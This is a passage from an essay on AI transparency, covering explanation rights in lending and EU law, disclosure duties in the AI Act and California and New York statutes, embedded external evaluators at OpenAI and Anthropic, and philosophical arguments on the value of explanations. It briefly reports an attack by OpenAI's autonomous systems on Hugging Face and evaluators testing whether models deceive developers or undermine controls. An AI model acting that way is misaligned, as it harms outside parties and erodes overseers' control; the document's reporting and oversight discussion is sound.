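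The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. The applicant who wanted a van might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if existing debt payments had taken a third of their income instead of more than half. Such an explanation can be short and does not reveal the formula. It is also selective, because lower debt payments may be only one of several changes that would have led to approval, and the lender chooses which to mention.

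Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK an explanation, and disclosure could not replace it. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the model worked, which could be a problem for firms that base their explanations on a simplified imitation of the model.

The CJEU also dealt with trade secrets differently from the court in Wisconsin. A firm that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Loomis's case, neither he nor the judge had seen how Northpointe weighed the factors.

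According to the judgment, the right's "main purpose" is to let people express their views on a decision and contest it. The court reasoned that the rights to do so would not fully protect people who did not understand the decision. This is an instrumental argument, close to the one Selbst and Powles had made. But the right is broader than this argument, because people do not have to say why they want the information, and an applicant could request it even after losing all interest in the loan.

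The right applies only to decisions that are solely automated. An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), had loosened this limit by treating a credit score as itself a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. But the right may still not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers some of those cases. It applies to high-risk systems, including programs that score borrowers and screen job applicants. If an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026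 as the starting date for this article.

Few American laws go beyond credit in this way. Colorado passed one in 2024 that covered adverse decisions on matters such as jobs or housing. If an AI system contributed to the decision, the organisation would have had to give the principal reasons and offer a chance to correct errors and appeal. The legislature postponed the law's start the following year.

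### From decisions to developers

All these rules start from a decision about a particular person. General-purpose models, which became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, do not fit that pattern well. A company that trains a model to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on its own does not know whom the model will affect. If the model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, there is no refusal to explain to the victims, who never applied for anything. They might have wanted to know beforehand how the company tested the model, what it found and what it did about the findings.

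Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mostly concerns whether people know that AI is present. Developers must design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, must generally disclose that the material is artificial. None of these disclosures explains how a system works. Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand, give information to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

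California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, deals more directly with danger. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments with each new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and incidents that put lives in immediate danger to the authorities within 24 hours. They also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

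New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The credit law of 1976 gave reasons only to the applicant. The California and New York laws give the public plans and summaries and give officials the accident reports, but they give no individual a right to an explanation. This suits the aim of preventing disasters, since an official who hears of an incident can act on it and a single user mostly cannot. One weakness is that the companies write the plans, run the tests and summarise the results themselves. SB 53 requires them to state how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

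### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic, another of the largest developers, made a similar commitment that autumn. The immediate cause, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), was alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

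Outside groups had usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it to the public. The danger can also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors everything it does, and an evaluator who sees only the model cannot judge those procedures. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that interest and others had made it earlier.

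Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require the team to redact certain sensitive ones.

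On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that bears on how quickly more powerful models will arrive. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

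Readers of that study can see where the gaps are, which a company's own report usually doesn't show. They still cannot check the conclusions against the evidence, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement to the extent that METR is competent and independent. In its announcement, Anthropic requires evaluators to be both, and specifies that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

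OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower than "employee-like access" might suggest. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

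Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought talking to employees was important because it shows evaluators what they have missed. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

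The companies have also kept some control over when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings come out. This delay is sensible when a finding would show attackers how to exploit a weakness, but it also means that the public may hear of a problem only after the company has dealt with it. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency", and METR's table of redactions is another example.

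Both programmes are voluntary, and outsiders may change little if they can observe but not act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### The reasons that guidelines give

While legislators and companies were working out these arrangements, many organisations published statements of principle about AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, most of them released after 2016, and sorted the contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 sets, ahead of justice and fairness in 68. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 documents and also found transparency the most common principle, in about four-fifths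 of them.

The agreement is partly a matter of labelling, because Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, communication and disclosure all as transparency. The disclosures that the guidelines recommended varied greatly, from source code to the possible impact of a system. Their reasons also differed. The review found that guidelines present transparency primarily as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some mention legal benefits or trust, and a few link it to dialogue, participation and democracy.

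The citations are spread more evenly across the reasons than this summary suggests. The review cites ten documents for reducing harm and improving AI, twelve for trust, and six for participation and democracy. Only 24 documents appear under any of the reasons. The citations may only be examples, or many of the 73 guidelines may have recommended transparency without giving a reason.

The least common reason given for transparency is that it limits the powerful. Private companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies wrote 18, and such organisations may be less likely than others to describe openness as something that the people under their power can demand of them.

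## Transparency as a means to accountability, trust and correction

Most guidelines that give a reason for transparency cite an effect it should have, such as fewer harmful errors. On the instrumental view, such effects are the only reasons for transparency. It is worth having when it makes organisations behave better, helps people decide whom to rely on, or brings mistakes to light. When it has no such effects, as in the case of the two lenders, the opaque alternative is no worse.

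Scholars of government were debating whether transparency is valuable in itself before machine learning raised the question for AI. In *Transparency*, Hood and Heald's (2006) collection of essays on open government, a chapter called "Transparency as a human right" comes directly before Heald's own, "Transparency as an instrumental value". In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022) restates his position and infers that transparency has to be traded off against anonymity, confidentiality, privacy and security. The inference needs some care, because people also have to trade off things that are good for their own sake, such as freedom and friendship. The distinctive claim of the instrumental view is that transparency is valuable only for its effects.

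Heald illustrates this with a curve. As transparency increases from zero, a government becomes more effective, up to a maximum. After that, more transparency makes it less effective, for example because constant exposure disrupts work and tempts officials to make their results look better than they are. Optimists and pessimists disagree about where the maximum lies. If transparency is only a means, there is no reason to go beyond it. Someone who also valued transparency for its own sake might accept a slightly less effective government in return for a more open one.

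Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They point out that much disclosure is ethically neutral, such as a notification that a new e-mail has arrived. They conclude that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", which can enable or impair other things that matter ethically, rather than an ethical principle in itself. Some of these things, such as safety and accountability, depend on information. When 13 million Firestone tyres turned out to be prone to sudden blow-outs, drivers needed to know about the defect to stay safe. Others, such as privacy, restrict the flow of information, and transparency then means telling people what the restrictions are. Disclosing false, partial or excessive information can also do harm.

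Turilli and Floridi's e-mail example shows that disclosure is not always valuable, but their argument needs more than that. Someone can think lenders owe applicants reasons without thinking all disclosure is valuable, just as a person can value honesty for its own sake without valuing every true remark.

Their notion of dependence also covers two relations. Publishing a tyre defect protects drivers by causing them to change their tyres, but a garage that replaced the tyres at a routine service without telling them would have protected them equally well. In informed consent, another of their examples, information is part of the consent itself, so nothing else could replace it. If such consent is valuable in itself, the information has constitutive value. The instrumental view is strongest where information works as a cause, as it does in the three mechanisms its defenders most often cite.

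### Accountability

The most familiar argument for transparency is that people behave better when others can see what they do. According to Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), this requires someone who is responsible for the decision and is able and willing to give reasons for it. Someone else must be entitled to ask for those reasons, and someone must be able to impose a sanction, which can be as mild as public blame or a loss of customers.

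Disclosure therefore improves an organisation's behaviour only if someone reads and understands the information and can penalise the organisation for what it has done. An organisation that expects this may behave better from the start, as the Senate committee of 1976 hoped lenders would.

The first link requires information that is true and reasonably complete. The energy company Enron published accounts that the accounting firm Andersen had worked on, but they did not give a true picture of its finances. Turilli and Floridi argue that an organisation should therefore disclose how it produced its information as well as the information itself. If an AI developer announces that its model passed 98 per cent of its safety tests, readers learn little unless they know who chose the tests and what happened in the other 2 per cent.

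The second link needs people who can obtain, understand and use the information. Heald says effective transparency requires such people, whereas nominal transparency requires only compliance with disclosure rules. Organisations learn to score well on nominal transparency, and effective transparency may fall while their scores keep rising. Heald calls this gap a "transparency illusion". His example is the British government, which international bodies rate highly for openness about public finances. For more than 25 years the Treasury maintained that it used partnerships with private firms because they gave better value for money, and denied that it wanted to keep the liabilities off its balance sheet. In May 2018 John Manzoni, chief executive of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that keeping them off the balance sheet was the key motivation.

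For the third link, the person sanctioned should be the one who could have acted differently. Loi and Spielkamp imagine an employee in a personnel department who uses software to rate job applicants. Her training was poor, so she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post she is filling. Her managers encourage her to use it for everything and leave her no time to do otherwise. Even if she explains her reasons truthfully to the applicant, the decision will still be a bad one. Punishing her would not affect the managers or the supplier, and the applicant may have no right to an answer from either.

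Few members of the public have the time or knowledge to start this process. Loi and Spielkamp suspect that they will do so only in the few cases that catch the media's attention. One solution is to give an auditor a legal right to truthful answers and let a court punish the organisation if it does not provide them. Then only the auditor has to understand the documents. But auditors must also answer to somebody, and Loi and Spielkamp remark that auditing in finance often fails, "sometimes spectacularly".

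When a company chooses to be audited, its main penalty for a bad result is damage to its reputation. Loi and Spielkamp hold that this counts as accountability only if the company's reputation depends on how well it controls its systems. In its work inside Anthropic, METR can publish unwelcome findings but cannot compel Anthropic to act on them, so this work makes Anthropic accountable only to the extent that the company would lose customers, staff or political goodwill over such findings.

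### Trust

Companies often say that transparency builds trust. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, observes that more trust may be good for business, but that developers have no moral duty to increase it. Their duty is to make systems that people can justifiably trust. Transparency supports justified trust if it helps people trust the systems that deserve it and distrust the rest.

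This mechanism also works only if the information would look different if the system were bad. The first lender's letter about debts is weak evidence, because a lender with a terrible model could have sent the same letter. A record of how often the model's past predictions came true would be stronger evidence. The reader must also be able to assess the information, or know someone who can, and must be willing to change their mind because of it.

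When the mechanism works, bad news lowers trust. Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) reviewed research on open government and found that transparency does not necessarily increase trust or improve government performance. The finding on trust is consistent with this version of the instrumental view, since citizens who discover that their government works badly ought to trust it less. The finding on performance is harder to reconcile with it, because accountability was supposed to improve performance.

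Cheon adopts the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which trustworthy people are competent at what others rely on them to do and treat that reliance as a reason to do it. A program can be competent, but it cannot treat anyone's reliance on it as a reason to act. Cheon therefore treats the whole arrangement of developers, operators, regulators and software as the object of trust. For example, an applicant who trusts a scoring model is trusting the people who built it, tested it and decided to use it.

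Cheon holds that explanations have two purposes. They help people subject to a decision to trust only what deserves trust, and they preserve the decision-maker's autonomy, meaning control over whether to accept a program's advice. Suppose a program tells a doctor that a patient has skin cancer, and the doctor does not know how it works or when it tends to fail. Cheon argues that even if the program is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor is no longer in a position to decide whether to follow it, and so can hardly answer to the patient for the result.

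This division helps to settle a dispute about who should receive explanations. The philosopher Scott Robbins argued earlier that only the decision-maker should. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the cause was a high debt-to-income ratio, but could not judge whether this was a good reason without knowing about lending. Cheon replies that explanations can be necessary for applicants without being sufficient. This is logically correct, but an instrumentalist will also want to know what else applicants need, because an explanation they cannot evaluate does not support justified trust until someone, such as a debt adviser or a consumer group, supplies the missing knowledge.

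### Correction

The third mechanism, correction, is the most concrete. For example, a rejected loan applicant learns that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid, tells the lender, and gets a new decision. This works only if the explanation mentions the incorrect fact, the applicant knows something the lender does not, there is someone she can tell, and that person is willing and able to correct the mistake.

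Applicants usually meet the second condition when the error concerns their own finances, but usually not when it concerns how the lender weighs them. Loomis, the defendant in Wisconsin, could likewise check the number of his arrests but not how much they had added to his score.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that these two kinds of error call for different kinds of transparency. To dispute the facts, people need to know what data the decision-maker used. To dispute the reasoning, they need an explanation, because someone can accept every fact in a file and still think the conclusion does not follow. He considers a substitute for explanations that Henin and Le Métayer proposed in 2021, in which people who object to a decision suggest a different rule for drawing the line, and the system tests it against its own. Buijsman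 doubts that this would work for an opaque model, since nobody is sure where such a model draws the line. A person could always find another system that gives the answer they want, but this would not show that it is better.

Correcting a model is harder than correcting a single decision. A lender can reverse one refusal by hand, but the model may make the same mistake about the next applicant. Sometimes the pattern of errors shows the cause. When Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, it was easy to guess that the moon's colour and shape were responsible. The causes of subtler faults cannot be guessed this way. Even engineers who know the cause can often do little except retrain the model on more or different data. Buijsman notes that researchers can now find and alter some of the parts of a network that produce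 a given behaviour, although they cannot always predict what else will change. As these methods improve, explanations of a model will become more useful to the people who have to fix it.

### Other benefits, and their limits

Loi and Spielkamp list three instrumental justifications for making information public, which partly overlap with these mechanisms. The first is the deterrent effect of exposure, which they illustrate with the American judge Louis Brandeis's saying that sunlight is the best disinfectant. The second is that outside experts and concerned citizens can find faults and suggest improvements, which is a form of correction. The third is informed choice, since people who know how a technology works can decide whether to use it. (They add a fourth justification, democratic self-government, which they do not regard as instrumental.)

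They acknowledge how much these reasons depend on circumstances. If exposure would not change an organisation's behaviour, the first reason does not support exposing it. A few selected experts may find the faults as well as the whole public would. Informed choice is of little use to people who cannot assess the technology or have no alternative to it, as when a tax office uses a program to select returns for inspection. An instrumentalist who takes these points seriously will support particular disclosures to particular people, but will see little reason to support transparency in general.

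### What could replace explanations

If transparency is only a means, other means can replace it, as automatic audits might replace a lender's letters. Several philosophers argue that explanations of AI decisions can already be replaced in this way, and Buijsman discusses three such arguments.

Alex John London, writing about medicine in 2019, points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. He argues that where causes are poorly understood, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable program to a more accurate one. Some patients would go undiagnosed as a result, and others would have unnecessary tests. The evidence is mixed on whether explainable programs really are less accurate.

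Durán and Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a program's recommendation, such as a dose of chemotherapy, if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They judge reliability not only by test scores but also by how people specified, coded, used and maintained the program, and whether its method fits what experts know. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

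In the 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan considers the purposes explanations are supposed to serve. She argues that reliability is enough to justify believing a program's output. Comparing results across groups is enough to prevent discrimination, and developers can correct many biases without understanding the program's internal workings. She thinks people can combine the program's output with their own judgement if they know which features of a case the program used. Buijsman finds this last claim unlikely, because people in experiments who saw lists of these features did not make better use of the program.

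Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, adds the simplest substitute, checking the answer. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will do a biopsy. Robbins sees no ethical value in knowing, once the result is in, which features of the mole led to the classification.

This works well for false alarms but less well for missed cancers. If the program wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may send the patient home without the biopsy that would have revealed the error. A doctor who knew why the program had cleared the mole might have noticed that something was wrong. For the substitute to be complete, doctors would have to biopsy at least a sample of the moles the program clears.

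Other answers cannot be checked at all. Nobody can find out whether an employer rejected the best candidate for a job. Robbins accepts that a person can hardly endorse or overrule such a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but he doubts that current methods of explaining opaque models supply those reasons. He compares these methods to asking an outside panel to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the panel speak to the committee. He advises avoiding opaque models wherever people need reasons, so although he argues that explanations add nothing of ethical value, he ends up favouring models that people can understand.

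Most of these arguments challenge the case for explanation and leave much of the case for disclosure intact. Reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone can prove it, but a hospital choosing between two programs needs test results to find out which one is reliable. To use Krishnan's remedy for discrimination, someone needs to know how the program's results differ between groups. If the critics are right, decision-subjects should expect fewer explanations, and regulators and other experts should see more test results. That would be a different kind of transparency, in some ways more demanding for the companies.

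Cheon agrees with London that people can justifiably take a pill nobody fully understands, provided it has proved safe and effective and they know when to use it. But people also expect fairness from a program that judges them, and Cheon claims that nobody can make sure of this unless the program is explainable. That claim seems too strong, because group comparisons of the kind Krishnan recommends do reveal some unfairness, as ProPublica's analysis of risk scores did. But such comparisons cannot assure an individual applicant that a lender refused her for a relevant reason. An instrumentalist can agree that this assurance is missing, but will ask what the applicant could do with it.

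### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

London also asks why AI should have to meet a standard that doctors do not. This complaint is common well beyond medicine. People often do not know why they decided as they did, and sincerely offer reasons they thought of afterwards. A sentencing judge can say which factors mattered most, but not how their brain weighted each one. Higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was truthful, although that opinion may rest on little more than an impression. Few people conclude that judges should stop sentencing. Those who make the complaint argue that demanding to see inside a neural network holds machines to a standard we have never applied to people, and could keep us from using programs that decide better than we do.

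The complaint of a double standard is a good answer to demands for complete access to a model's internal workings, but not to requests for ordinary reasons, such as which facts counted against an applicant or what would have changed the result. People give one another such reasons all the time, and those who make the complaint mostly accept that programs should give them too. They think methods for producing such reasons already exist. Robbins disputes this, because a short list of factors may not match what the model really did. Human reasons have the same defect, but Buijsman points out that other people can still examine them and decide whether they support the decision.

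Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have replied that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that automated transport is one area where it may be. There is a good instrumental argument for this. A technical explanation of a self-driving car's crash may help engineers correct the fault in every car that runs the same software, whereas a description of a tired driver's brain cells would not help anyone prevent the next crash.

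The same reasoning can also justify asking for less transparency from machines than from people. A lender can test its model on thousands of slightly altered applications, but a loan officer given the same test would get bored, remember earlier cases and guess its purpose. If such tests find errors well, an instrumentalist needs explanations less from the model than from the officer. We have no reason to expect one standard to suit both, because how much an explanation adds depends on what else we can find out.

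### Accurate models and good decisions

Buijsman grants London and the other critics, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He objects that the model's accuracy is the wrong measure of those outcomes. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on the person and the model together.

The same model can lead to different numbers of correct diagnoses, depending on how a doctor uses it. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 correctly. If the doctor always follows the model, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If the doctor sticks to their own opinion whenever the two disagree, only 80 do, the same as without the model. Now suppose the doctor's own opinion is right for six of the ten patients whom the model gets wrong. A doctor who overruled the model in only those six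 cases would diagnose 96 patients correctly.

Buijsman cites experiments suggesting that people find this last kind of appropriate reliance difficult. Some ignore good advice, and others stop thinking and accept bad advice. He argues that good explanations would help with both problems. A sceptical doctor who sees that the program has identified the right symptoms has a reason to defer to it. A busy doctor is more likely to check the program's answer if checking takes less effort than starting from scratch.

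He concedes that the usual methods of explaining AI have made little difference in experiments, though a few explanations designed for a particular task have done better. He thinks the usual methods fail because they do not give people any real understanding of the system, so the experiments do not show what understanding would achieve. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test. Until there are more explanations that people understand, the idea that understanding leads to better decisions will remain partly a prediction.

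Buijsman's other argument, which depends less on how doctors or loan officers behave in the moment, is that a model's accuracy when it is first used does not settle how good its decisions will be five years later. That also depends on whether people can challenge mistakes and whether developers can work out what caused them. A slightly less accurate system could end up making better decisions than a more accurate one if its errors are found and fixed and the other's are not. Buijsman offers no figures on how often this happens, but the critics, who judge systems by their reliability, have to take the possibility into account.

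### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes that the decision must be explainable, rather than the model. An organisation can use an opaque model so long as the people who make the final decision can explain that decision fully without mentioning the model. Requiring the model itself to be explainable would keep opaque models out of all important decisions, since nobody can yet explain them well enough. His proposal rules out the most common arrangement, in which the program recommends an answer and a person approves or rejects it, but it allows several others.

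One of his examples is a program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it to a colleague or the patient in familiar medical terms.

In another example, a health insurer uses a program to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough, and checks some of them to make sure the program stays accurate. The rest go to an employee, who assesses them without the program's help and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get an explanation from the person who refused it. The insurer cannot explain its automatic approvals in the same way, but Buijsman thinks reliability is enough to justify them, because nobody needs to contest an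 approval.

His third example fits less well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one program examined the same images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of cancer, the woman went for further tests. The trial detected more cancers with less work. Buijsman says that a radiologist has looked at every case and that the final diagnosis does not depend on the program. Both points are true, but when only the program finds signs of cancer, nobody can explain why the woman has to come back, except by saying that the program flagged her. He acknowledges that false alarms in screening can have very serious consequences, so this unexplained decision is an important one.

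A doctor using the sepsis program can explain the diagnosis from the tests, but not why the program failed to suggest another test that would have revealed a different illness. Buijsman therefore argues that doctors must stay skilled at choosing tests themselves. If they gradually leave this to the program, their explanation will still be true, but it will omit how the tests were chosen, which is part of the decision.

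Still, the proposal appeals to anyone who values transparency for its results, because it keeps much of what an opaque model is good at while letting people question and correct the decisions that hurt them. A lender could let the model approve the clearest applications and pass the others to a loan officer who does not see the score. The officer could then honestly write the first lender's letter about debts. This would cost more than letting the model decide everything, and the officer might refuse some people whom the model would rightly have accepted. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system leads to better results, even after counting the mistakes that people make in using it and those that go uncorrected, there is no outcome-based argument for choosing a less accurate process that people can explain.

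## Transparency as something owed to persons in its own right

Someone who thinks the second lender wronged the van applicant needs an argument that does not depend on outcomes. Most such arguments are versions of the claim that withholding reasons from someone fails to treat them as a person. They differ a good deal over what treating someone as a person involves, and some depend on outcomes more than they first appear to.

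### Three arguments that opacity dehumanises

Nathan Colaner argues in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* that explanations have intrinsic value because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. He offers arguments from participation, from knowledge and from actualization (the full development of one's capacities), and holds that each is compelling on its own. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, summarises what we stand to lose according to each argument. The steps below are a reconstruction from that summary.

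The argument from participation runs:

1. Shutting people out of decisions about their own lives treats them as things to process.
2. People cannot take part in a decision unless they know what it depends on.
3. When nobody can explain a system, the people it decides about do not know what its decisions depend on.
4. So using such a system to decide about people can dehumanise them.

The second premise is plausible, since an applicant who doesn't know whether debts or addresses matter can only guess what to mention. But it concerns what people know before a decision. Both lenders sent their letters afterwards, when the applicant could no longer take part, so the argument does not favour the first lender. It would favour a third lender who, before deciding, told the applicant that the debts looked too heavy and asked whether the figures left anything out. Suppose they left nothing out, and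 this lender refused the loan too. Many people would still say that it treated the applicant better than the other two did. Buijsman's main arguments concern outcomes, but in discussing Kate Vredenburgh's defence of informed self-advocacy, he accepts that people's ability to steer outcomes matters even if the outcomes are exactly the same.

The argument from knowledge is more direct:

1. Part of living a human life is knowing what shapes it.
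2. AI systems shape people's lives when they decide about loans, jobs or medical treatment.
3. People cannot know how an unexplainable system affects them.
4. So such a system can deprive them of part of a human life.

This argument favours the first lender, but only if the applicant reads the letter.

The argument from actualization builds on participation:

1. People develop fully only if they take a meaningful part in decisions that affect them.
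2. They cannot take a meaningful part in decisions that nobody can explain.
3. So unexplainable systems can stunt their development, which is dehumanising.

Colaner cites Aristotle, who thought that living well consists in exercising human capacities well. One unexplained refusal does not stunt those capacities, but a lifetime in which opaque systems settle most things that matter might. The damage would then be a consequence of opacity, so this argument fails the same-outcomes test. Khalili's own case against opacity also rests on a consequence, which an instrumentalist can take just as seriously. Khalili thinks that opaque systems suit people who do not care about the reasons for decisions, and that using these systems helps to produce such people.

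All three arguments also depend on the claim that opacity is what dehumanises people, but the cause might be automation. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports that many participants in a laboratory study found algorithmic decisions impersonal and dehumanising, even though the decisions came with explanations. One participant inferred from the exact figures in some explanations that the computer was applying arbitrary thresholds, which seemed "mean".

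### A claim to understand one's own situation

A defender of transparency can also start from the value of knowledge, without mentioning dehumanisation. Ross counted knowledge as good in itself, and thought that people have several basic duties, any of which another may outweigh in a particular case. The philosopher Robert Audi later tied these duties to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. A duty of transparency follows quite naturally from these duties. Sharing knowledge does people good, and withholding it can be unjust. Honesty requires that what an organisation tells people is true. An organisation that takes on power over the public arguably makes an implicit promise to be open about how it uses that power. Other duties can outweigh the duty of transparency, but it remains a reason for openness even then. For example, police may refuse to say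 what would stop their cameras from reading a number plate, because the answer would help criminals escape.

On this account transparency is a moral duty, but its value is instrumental because only the knowledge it leads to is good in itself. If the applicant throws the letter away unread, there is no knowledge, and so no reason on this account to prefer that the lender sent it. Even if the applicant reads it, knowing why a lender refused a loan one no longer wants may be worth very little for its own sake, like knowing how many bricks there are in the lender's office. The argument from an implicit promise is stronger, since a broken promise can wrong someone who never notices, but it applies only if the lender made such a promise.

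Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, explain why some knowledge matters more than the rest. One of their cases is Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in July 2015 that left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. She wanted him to live with her. The manager of her apartment complex checked him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic screening product, which reported that his criminal record disqualified him. The report gave no details of the record, and Mikhail had no convictions. The manager, who knew no more about the record than Arroyo did, turned him down.

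Information could have helped her to act, for instance by contesting the report, which Rubel and colleagues call practical agency. It could also have helped her to decide what to think and feel about the refusal, which they call cognitive agency. If she had known that an automated check treated withdrawn charges as decisive and ignored her son's present condition, she could have judged whether to be angry and with whom, rather than guessing from the refusal alone.

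The argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Hill's account of deception, on which even a kind lie that changes nothing a person does can wrong them, because it keeps them from interpreting their own situation. Rubel and colleagues extend this from lies to silence about important matters. This is the weakest step, because a liar interferes with someone's understanding, while a person who keeps quiet may only fail to improve it. We don't usually think strangers owe us every fact that would help us make sense of our lives. The step is easier to accept when the silent party made the decision and has the facts.

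The claim they defend covers only decisions that affect significant parts of someone's life, and other considerations can override it. It is stronger when a system purports to judge people on things they are responsible for. It also requires fairly little disclosure. Arroyo would need to know that an automated system did the checking, what its important limitations were and which factors counted most, but she would not need a formula.

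Cognitive agency does well on the same-outcomes test. Even if nothing Arroyo could learn would have changed where her son lived, she would still have wanted to know whether to blame the manager, the company or some incident in her son's past. The van applicant's claim is weaker, because the refusal had stopped mattering before the letter came, but the applicant would still have a claim even if the letter went unread. A hospital that keeps a patient's file open to her respects her right to see it even if she never looks, and the first lender likewise let the applicant decide whether to know.

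### Reciprocity and the dignity of litigants

Another argument starts from what the decision-maker asks of the decision-subject, rather than from what the decision-subject needs. A lender expects applicants to state their income, debts and addresses truthfully and to explain anything odd, such as a year without work, and it judges them by their answers. If it will not explain its own judgement, it claims a right to explanations that it denies to them. On this view the lender has a duty to give reasons whether or not anyone demands them, so the second lender fell short even if both letters went unread.

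It is hard to say what a fair return for the applicant's answers would be. The lender could reply that it gave one by considering the application, which was what the applicant wanted. People who think of the exchange as a trade will accept that. Others will say that those who demand reasons must be ready to give them, which is closer to the idea of reciprocity. Giving reasons can also have an instrumental defence. Joshua Brand, a researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris, describes explainability as a means of preserving human control, because people who have explanations can justify a decision and so take responsibility for it.

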